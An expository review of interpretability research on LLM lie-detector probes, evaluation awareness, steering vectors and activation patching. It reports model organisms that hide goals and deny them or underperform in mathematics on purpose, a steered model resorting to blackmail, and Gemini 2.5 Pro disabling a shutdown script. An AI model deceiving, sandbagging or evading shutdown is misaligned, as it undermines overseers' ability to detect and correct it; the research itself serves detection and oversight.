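Researchers often get such examples by instructing a model to be honest in some conversations and dishonest in others. Each example then has two labels, which instruction the model received and whether it lied, but these may rarely disagree. If the model lies at rate d₀ under the honest instruction and d₁ under the dishonest one, and the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree in a share ½[(1 − d₀) + d₁] of cases where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie.

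An obedient model is a poor source of data for training a lie detector. If the model always obeys, the labels for lying and for being instructed to lie always agree, so a researcher cannot use the data to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector. If the labels agree in 95% of cases, the researcher needs about 500 cases to obtain 25 disagreements, and at 99% about 2,500.

In one test, Jayabahu inserted responses that did not mention the bit, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still told the honest from the dishonest instruction, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when test cases shared episodes with the training data and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new. A high score on such data is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

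*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B on a more varied dataset, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous. The detector separated truthful responses from instructed deception almost perfectly but barely distinguished them from spontaneous deception.

Wording can have the same effect. In one dataset examined in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), 125 of 139 lies by a Llama model were denials of knowing an answer. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using the activations, detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe with a similar score on these data might have learned only to recognize such denials.

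### Several kinds of truth

The next question is whether one probe can cover many kinds of truth and lying. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
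- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for any one type worked well on the others, but nearly all of them failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One dataset contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted its true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected.

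A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, almost matching probes trained on each domain separately. Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain or a few. A probe trained on one domain may use a mixture of these, so it could fail on other domains even if a general direction exists. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found partial sharing, with probes based on 16 descriptions of deception falling into five clusters with similar scores.

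To find the specific directions, Ying and colleagues first removed the general ones from the activations and then trained a new probe on each domain. Each probe remained accurate on its own domain but was close to chance on the others. They also found that transfer between sycophantic lies and other types was better before Llama was trained as a chat assistant. For the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the other types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after.

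The joint probe was trained on both sycophantic lies and the dishonest-person prompts, so its success is weaker evidence of generality than success on unseen domains would be. Cross-validation tested it on new examples, but Ying and colleagues do not report a test that left either domain out of training. The result shows that one linear probe can fit all the domains, but a developer also needs to know whether it would recognise a kind of lie that nobody had thought to include.

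The sycophancy data also have their own alias. In each honest example, the user's suggestion matched the model's original answer, while in each lie it differed and the model gave in. A probe could therefore learn to detect that the user is wrong, judged by the model's original answer, without learning whether the model is lying. Adding cases in which the user is wrong and the model keeps its original answer would separate the two.

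The general direction was also worse for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured the difference in log-probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answer and an incorrect one. Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions suited the factual directions, while the general direction may have included variation related to sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may combine several specific ones that the model uses, which would make it more suitable for detection than for control.

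### Testing on contexts left out of training

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide the kind of test that the joint probe lacked. They asked three models questions while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it was sincere for the character.

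At first, true answers came with the ordinary prompt and false ones with the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
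|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

The probe in the top row is the researchers' own. Its training data differ from those in the second row mainly in adding questions where the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. The data include both the true and the false answer to each question, labelled by whether the answer is actually true. In these cases the true answer goes against the prompt's instruction, and it is also the less likely output, because the model would almost certainly have given the false answer.

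Its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, since the training data separated those concepts. The score of 0.976 is more informative because no character appeared in the training data. A single well-chosen context fixed most of the failures on a different kind of prompt, and it helped more than a large dataset did. The probe in the last row was trained on almost 130,000 responses and still tracked obedience.

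Other aliases probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for known confounders, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. Something other than those confounders must have caused the low score.

Researchers also disagree about what these probes should detect. If a prompt asks for false claims and the model states a fact, Ying and colleagues label the statement a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues label it honest. Under Ying and colleagues' labels, doing what the user expects counts as honest in both the factual data and the dishonest-person data, so those two contexts cannot rule out a probe that detects compliance. Their sycophancy data could rule it out, because the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples. Before choosing contexts, a researcher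 has to decide how to label statements that are true but not compliant, or compliant but false.

### A larger mixture of lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used far more contexts. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and aimed to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In most families, the transcripts contain a truthful or false reply, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then a final answer of yes or no. All four combinations occur, so neither the word "yes" nor an earlier false reply reveals on its own whether the final answer is false.

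A reader could tell whether each training example was false, either from the transcript or because the fact was well known. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader could recognise from the transcript. For example, two models might both deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. They tested eight model organisms, which they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

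This is encouraging evidence of transfer to a new kind of lie, but a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe.

The low score of 0.63 may reflect a wrong label rather than a bad probe. That organism learned in training to underperform in mathematics, but it may not have represented this as its goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

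### Lies and the recognition of tests

Deception experiments usually take place in staged scenarios, which models can often recognise as tests. A probe meant to detect deception may therefore detect this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, instead. Suppose a model recognises a staged test in half of its runs, and lies in 80% of those runs and 20% of the others. A probe that reads only whether the model recognises a test would have an AUROC of 0.8 as a lie detector. In real use, where the model recognised no tests, the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.5. If the model instead lied less often when it recognised a test, the probe would learn to treat the absence of a test as a sign of lying and might flag every real conversation.

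Keeping recognition constant is not enough either. In the earlier example with h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂, let c₁ be lying and c₂ the recognition of a test. If c₂ never changes in the training data, the average difference between lies and honest answers is a multiple of (1, 0). A probe that uses this difference as its direction measures h₁, which also rises with c₂. This doesn't affect how the probe ranks the training examples, but it can change the ranking once recognition varies. Only a context where a rival concept and the target take different values can exclude the rival, such as one with lies told without recognition and honest answers given with it.

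This concern applies to the mixture of 28 families. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their data are largely artificial and consist almost entirely of simple evaluations or unrealistic settings. Pairing the same conversations with true and false answers should prevent the model's recognition of an artificial setting from predicting the label, but the data still include few lies in situations that look real.

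One could try to measure recognition with another probe and correct for it, but such probes have aliases too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so Devbunova also rewrote user requests in such formats and added conversational test questions. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

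| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and ordinary requests | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test questions | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A probe trained on the usual data detected format instead of context, and training on every combination of format and context largely corrected this. But the user requests in both formats all came from one collection, and the test questions came from others, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise the source. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although these prompts were written for tests. A deception study that used this probe to control for a model's recognition that it is being tested could therefore miss that recognition.

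Better labels are becoming available for when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that earlier methods could not label individual cases of recognition while also keeping the model from mentioning it. The paper uses a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises a test. Another model organism adds type hints to its Python code in tests but not in real use. If researchers could also make such models lie, they could compare lies with and without the marker. However, recognition produced by training might differ from the kind that arises naturally.

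The UK AI Security Institute instead varies the setting, running tasks from its researchers' everyday use of a coding agent in its testing software (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The tasks stay realistic while the environment changes, much as Devbunova's rewrites change only the format of a request. Honest work on these tasks could supply examples of a model recognising a test without deceiving.

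It is uncertain how strongly recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models saying they are in a test has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that how well a model recognises tests does not predict whether it acts on this knowledge or can control it. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

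The hardest examples to obtain are lies a model tells when it takes the situation to be real. Researchers who stage such a case have to keep the model from detecting the test, and those who wait for one in actual use have to find out that the model lied.

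## Does an identified concept give selective control?

A direction that detects a concept may be a poor choice for changing it. For example, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found worked well as a probe in every domain, but steering with it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers. Unlike detection, steering also depends on what later layers do with the activations that encode the concept.

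### Encoding and use

In the two-concept example, with h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂, adding the harmfulness column, (1, 0), raises harmfulness (c₁) without changing alarming vocabulary (c₂). Suppose later layers set the strength of refusal to h₁ − h₂, which equals c₁, and the formality of the reply to half that amount. Steering with (1, 0) then raises refusal by 1 and formality by 0.5. The column is correct, but refusal and formality both depend on harmfulness alone, so no edit to these activations can change refusal without changing formality.

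An operator can't confirm from the replies alone that the column is right, either. Adding (0, −1) has the same effect on refusal and formality, although it also lowers vocabulary by one unit.

### When two vectors steer alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this problem is general. For a small edit, the change in the model's logits is approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each activation. If a vector v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect on the logits.

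For example, if the output responds only to h₁, then steering with (1, 0) and (1, 5) has the same effect. But the Jacobian depends on the prompt. If the output on another prompt responds to h₁ + h₂, the first vector raises it by 1 and the second by 6. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for all prompts and strengths, but their proof covers only one Jacobian at a time. To satisfy the definition, v₀ would have to be in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt. If each Jacobian had rank 100 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 41 prompts with sufficiently different Jacobians would leave no nonzero vector that meets this condition.

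The two vectors' effects can also differ more when the edits are larger. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂² and both activations start at zero. The Jacobian's entry for h₂ is zero there, so the two vectors are equivalent in the linear approximation. They raise the output by 0.01 and 0.0125 at a strength of 0.01, but by 1 and 26 at a strength of 1.

If some directions had no effect on later layers for any prompt, some ambiguity would remain, because vectors that differed only in those directions would produce identical outputs. That wouldn't matter for steering, but it would matter for anyone who took the vector to represent the concept. Before-and-after pairs can help because they provide evidence from the activations. The theorem for sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) uses only differences between activations, not the model's outputs, so the null-space argument doesn't contradict it.

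### Testing for equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts, then added a random vector perpendicular to the result. They used classifiers to score the steered outputs for the trait and compared the scores with and without the random vector using Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). They treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

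Other tests were less favourable. With 50 random vectors, Cohen's d averaged between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across several prompt types, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but calculating d involves dividing by the standard deviation, so higher variance should normally make it smaller.

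The logits provide a more direct test, because adding a vector from the null space should leave them almost unchanged. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed them 54 to 105% as much as the steering vector did. Venkatesh and Kurapath divide this change by the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one, and report ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. However, replacing the vector changes the activations about √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular one. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

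They also estimated that most of the activation space is inert, because activations varied little in most directions across 200 prompts. They acknowledge that they did not verify that changes in those directions leave the output unaffected. With one vector per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would look inert even if it affected the output.

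In the experiments, many vectors get similar scores from a classifier for one trait, but they may still affect the output differently. A formality classifier, for instance, would not detect a change in truthfulness. To find side effects, researchers have to measure several concepts at once.

### Scoring features for four concepts

Mueller and colleagues did this with their artificial sentences, each labelled for four concepts. Before steering, they measured how cleanly features represented each concept.

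The MCC is calculated from only the best-matching feature for each concept, so a low score doesn't show what went wrong. The score can also be too high if the concepts are correlated in the test data. For example, if harmfulness and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.9, a single feature that measures only vocabulary gives an MCC of 0.95. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on 1,007 sentences without built-in correlations.

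They also used four scores from the DCI-ES set. Computing them involves training classifiers to predict the concepts from the features and recording how much each feature contributes.

- Disentanglement is 1 if each feature helps predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally.
- Completeness is 1 if each concept depends on only one feature, and 0 if it depends on all of them equally.
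- Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together.
- Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier is enough to do so.

The table shows how these scores can diagnose a problem that the MCC hides. It assumes two independent concepts, each present in half of all texts.

| Features | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
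| One per concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two per concept, each active in half of the texts with that concept | 0.58 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two equal mixtures of both concepts | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The MCC is higher for the mixtures than for the split features, even though only the split features keep the concepts apart.

Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness, as the split features in the table do. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might not change its target concept but would rarely change other concepts.

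### Steering the features

For each concept value, such as the past tense, the researchers took the feature most correlated with it and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A linear probe at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table shows the averages, and the correlation in it is between science and positive sentiment in the training data. A top-k SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

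| Features from | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Contrary to expectations, the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one in every condition. At a selectivity of 0.37, their total was about 2.7 times the intended change. That total covers seven to nine values, so a typical unintended change was roughly a third of the intended one. It also counts some changes twice, since a shift from active to passive voice affects the log-odds of both. Some individual features were much more selective, and the best SSAE feature reached 1.29.

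This may be partly because detecting a concept and controlling it require different features. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that the two sets of features hardly overlap. When they instead chose features by their estimated effect on the probe, steering had larger effects but was slightly less selective.

Steering two features at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Suppose steering a science feature raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering a sentiment feature raises sentiment by 2 and science by 0.5. Steering both would raise science by 3.5 and sentiment by 3. The features don't interact, but neither is selective, because each changes both concepts.

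Additive side effects are at least predictable. If they also scale with steering strength, an operator could raise science alone by steering the sentiment feature in the opposite direction at half strength. This works only for side effects that someone has measured.

The additivity is less informative for SSAEs. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the probe is also applied. Adding a vector there changes a linear probe's logits by a fixed amount, so the effects must add up. Later layers also can't have caused the SSAEs' side effects, so the SSAEs' vectors or the probes must have blended several concepts. The other SAEs were in a middle layer, so their additivity is a finding about the model, and later layers may have contributed to their side effects.

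### Complete correlation and the SSAE theorem

Mueller and colleagues say that SSAE theory predicts the stable MCC they found at complete correlation. But the theorem requires pairs in which only one of the two concepts changes, and the data would have no such pairs if the labels for science and positive sentiment always matched. They accept in a footnote that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

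The way Mueller and colleagues built the data may resolve the conflict. They increased the share of positive sentences within science but sampled sentiment evenly within the other subjects, so even if every science sentence is positive, a third of the others are too. Two news sentences can then differ only in sentiment, and a positive news sentence can differ from a positive science sentence only in subject. With four equally common subjects, the correlation between the science and positive labels would be 0.58 instead of 1. They also note that they matched each intended correlation only as closely as they could.

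If this happened, the data had the variety that the theorem requires. They still violated its condition that changes vary continuously, because each label has only a few possible values. If the labels did always match, the theorem can't explain the stable score.

Text from steered models suggests that SAEs can still mix concepts that are highly correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues used a top-k SAE feature to steer Gemma towards science after the words "Once upon a time". The story was about a girl with a rare genetic disorder when the SAE was trained on uncorrelated concepts, and about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition when it was trained at the highest correlation. They report that steering with SAEs trained at that correlation tended to change several concepts.

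### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt, the base, with the corresponding activations from another, the source. If the replaced activations encode a concept, the output should change to match the source's value of that concept.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory for comparing a network with a simpler causal model in this way. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A researcher suspects that it first computes whether the left pair matches. In the base input, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the left pair doesn't match. Copying the source's value for the left pair into the causal model's run on the base input changes the model's answer to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching. If the researcher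 has found where the network stores this value, copying those activations from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the causal model.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activations to copy. The method rotates the activations into new perpendicular directions and adjusts the rotation until swapping the values along some of those directions gives the predicted outputs.

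A swap can get a perfect score even when it changes more than one concept. In the two-concept example, suppose refusal depends only on harmfulness, and the source is more harmful than the base by 2. Swapping along the correct probe, (1, −1), adds (1, −1) to the base's activations. This raises harmfulness by exactly 2, so the model refuses as predicted and the accuracy is 100%, but it also lowers vocabulary by 1. No swap along a single direction can transfer harmfulness alone here, because the columns for the two concepts are not perpendicular.

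A swap can also change the output through a route that is normally inactive. Suppose h₁ is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. The output equals h₂, which is always 0 in ordinary runs. Swapping the component along (1, 1) from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. This happens because the swapped component includes both activations, so a difference in h₁ between the source and the base changes h₂.

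*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such cases. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that dormant pathways can make an account of the mechanism misleading. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations from distributed alignment search still predict and control behaviour. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to change the output, but it doesn't show how the model normally produces that output.

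### Several alignments, one perfect score

Researchers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from these tests. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

Méloux and colleagues checked whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a tiny network to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was true, then searched for places in it that might implement either of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Across many small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such mapping. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

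Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of mappings, up to about four tasks. Language models perform far more tasks, so the problem could be smaller for them, but nobody can list all the mappings in such a large network to check.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that if the map between activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The other main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from its activations and replace them with activations that produce the required answer.

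The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples, even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model. The evidence therefore depends on assuming linearity, as it does in the SSAE theorem.

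### Steering in laboratory evaluations

Developers already use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using SAE features and contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a scenario as fictional or as real, and that the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector raised the model's misalignment score from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, describes a similar experiment. So does its card for Claude Mythos, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

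The increase to 8% may show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. But prompts that contrast fiction with reality could also change how seriously the model takes the consequences of its actions, and a strong edit in any direction might disrupt its usual behaviour. To interpret the score, we need to compare it with the scores for suitable control vectors.

The forum post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* uses such controls. Its original vector mixed two contrasts: whether a machine or a human grades the answer, and whether the grade depends on correctness or quality. The author built a separate vector for each contrast by removing its overlap with the other, and also used a random vector of the same length as the original. The separated vectors had cosine similarities of 0.45 and 0.46 with the original, so the original contained a similar amount of each.

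Removing the overlap isolates a concept only if the columns are perpendicular. In the two-concept example, removing the vocabulary direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which raises harmfulness by 1 but lowers vocabulary by 0.5.

Steering meant to hide a test from a model may also reveal the test, because the model may detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had steered them. The best model detected steering in 95.5% of cases with concepts left out of training and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Models without this training may be much worse at detecting steering, but evaluators can't assume that it is undetectable.

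### Tests for a claimed concept

A developer can test a vector that is supposed to represent harmfulness by repeating the whole procedure that produced it with different random seeds and samples of data. If the resulting vectors differ by more than sign and length, the data and method have not identified a single direction. Even if the vectors agree, they may all represent something correlated with harmfulness, such as alarming vocabulary. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), which applies distributed alignment search to grammar, trains each intervention with five seeds and also trains a control on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If the control worked equally well, the result would reflect the flexibility of the method more than the properties of the model.

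Another test is to apply the vector in contexts not used to find it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that identifiability gives a principled reason to expect steering to transfer, because fewer alternatives fit the original data. For harmfulness, the new contexts should include harmful requests in plain words and harmless ones in alarming words. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, since the maps for random networks also worked on those. Running the same procedure on a model with random weights would help detect this problem.

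An intervention can fail even on ordinary held-out examples. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of distributed alignment search to look for the carried digit in addition problems. On 64 held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one model and 12.5% in another. These scores show that the interventions had not isolated the carry, though the models may still compute one. The study also measured how often all the other digits stayed the same, which is a simple check for side effects.

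Checking for off-target effects can show that an edit that seems useful is not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits to the parts of a model's activations associated with language. The edit that most improved accuracy on mathematics problems also made the model drift away from the language of the question. As a result, the edited model gave fewer answers that were both correct and in the right language than the unedited model did.

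For the harmfulness vector, a developer could measure vocabulary, language, accuracy and tone at several steering strengths, and compare the changes with those from random vectors of the same length. Some side effects may be consequences of harmfulness itself, like the formality in the first example. To check, the developer could vary how harmful the requests are while keeping their wording as similar as possible. If the replies become more formal by the same amount as they did under steering, the formality comes from how the model uses the concept, and a more accurate vector would not remove it.

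## Is a guarantee useful when its assumptions cannot be fully checked?

A developer can run all of those tests on a harmfulness vector without knowing any theorem about identifiability. The theorems are worth the extra effort only if they help researchers predict or prevent failures that ordinary testing would miss. Researchers disagree about whether the theorems do this, partly because nobody can fully check the assumptions on a language model.

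### Three levels of claim about refusal

The position paper by Joshi and colleagues makes the case for theory. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts claims into three levels according to the evidence they need. For refusal, the levels correspond to these questions:

- **Association:** Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does editing the activations change how often the model refuses? A steering experiment can answer this for the prompts it tests.
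- **Counterfactual:** Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, made the model comply with a harmful request. Would the model have refused this same prompt if certain activations had been different?

To answer the counterfactual question, a researcher must hold everything else about the original run fixed, which is easier for activations than for concepts. The researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random seed, so that only the edited activations and their consequences differ. But to determine what the model would have done if it had represented the request as more harmful, the researcher must also know which other concepts would have changed.

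Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations, with some human oversight. The wording went beyond the evidence in 53.5% of claims, usually by one level. For example, a paper might show that editing some components changes a behaviour, then call those components "the circuit" for it, which implies that no other components could produce the behaviour.

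This percentage depends heavily on the annotator. When seven language models classified the same claims using identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% this time. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the evidence but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the preset threshold of 0.6. It was only 0.11 for the annotators' confidence in their answers.

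Common words cause much of the difficulty. The annotators' instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore overstates its evidence by two levels under the instructions, but uses the word correctly under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the percentage to judge whether findings are reliable. The review shows that many claims are ambiguous, but not how many would fail on new data.

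Their argument about prediction is stronger. They point out that methods often work in one setting and fail in another. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. They argue that a theorem shows which assumption to check and which failure to expect if that assumption is false. A developer who knows that an SSAE's training pairs always change sentiment and topic together can predict before testing that the SSAE's features may mix the two, and can add pairs that change only one.

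### Judging methods by tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a different view in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. Researchers then need a proxy task they can attempt on current models to measure progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success would convince them that they had made progress.

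The team's experience with SAEs shaped this view. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, but it was unclear what the improvements meant. It learned more by using SAEs for specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but this proved mostly false.

In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, a steering vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts worked best. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this experiment to argue for simple methods, and recommends trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated.

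In one of their own investigations, researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. From the model's written reasoning, they guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this explanation without identifying any concept in the activations. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

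Google DeepMind also warns that a method can succeed at a proxy task without advancing the goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to test on different data.

### Can success at a task exclude the wrong explanation?

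Joshi and colleagues reply that this advice depends on identifiability. Success at a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. They think the SAE probes failed on new data because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is an example. According to Google DeepMind, many steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it resort to blackmail, as another vector did. The model's silence about the test is therefore not enough to identify which vector removed its recognition of the test. The blackmail is not enough either, because a vector could cause it by changing something else. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem, but their theory does not solve it here, because a single pair of prompts falls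 far short of the conditions of their theorems.

Unlike a theorem, a held-out test can give a guarantee without assumptions about concepts or the mixing map. Suppose a harmfulness probe makes no mistakes on 300 new requests. If these are a random sample of the requests it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. This guarantee no longer applies if attackers start writing harmful requests in plain words.

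A theorem could cover that change. If the probe measures harmfulness itself and the mixing map stays fixed, a different mixture of topics and vocabulary can't cause errors. But if any of the theorem's assumptions is false, it provides no error rate, even for familiar requests. A developer who can't verify the assumptions therefore still needs held-out tests.

Theorems may be more useful for choosing those tests. A tester can check only for rival concepts that someone has thought of, such as vocabulary or length, whereas a theorem's conditions exclude all rivals within a broad class, including unnamed ones. Each condition also suggests something to check, such as whether the target concept ever changes without the concepts that usually accompany it.

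There is little evidence yet that this works better than an experienced researcher's judgement. The lie detector that transferred well to role-playing models did so because its developers chose a good training context, which they found without a theorem. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance. In a fair test, one group of researchers would use the theory to predict which contexts will break a set of probes, and another group would make predictions without it.

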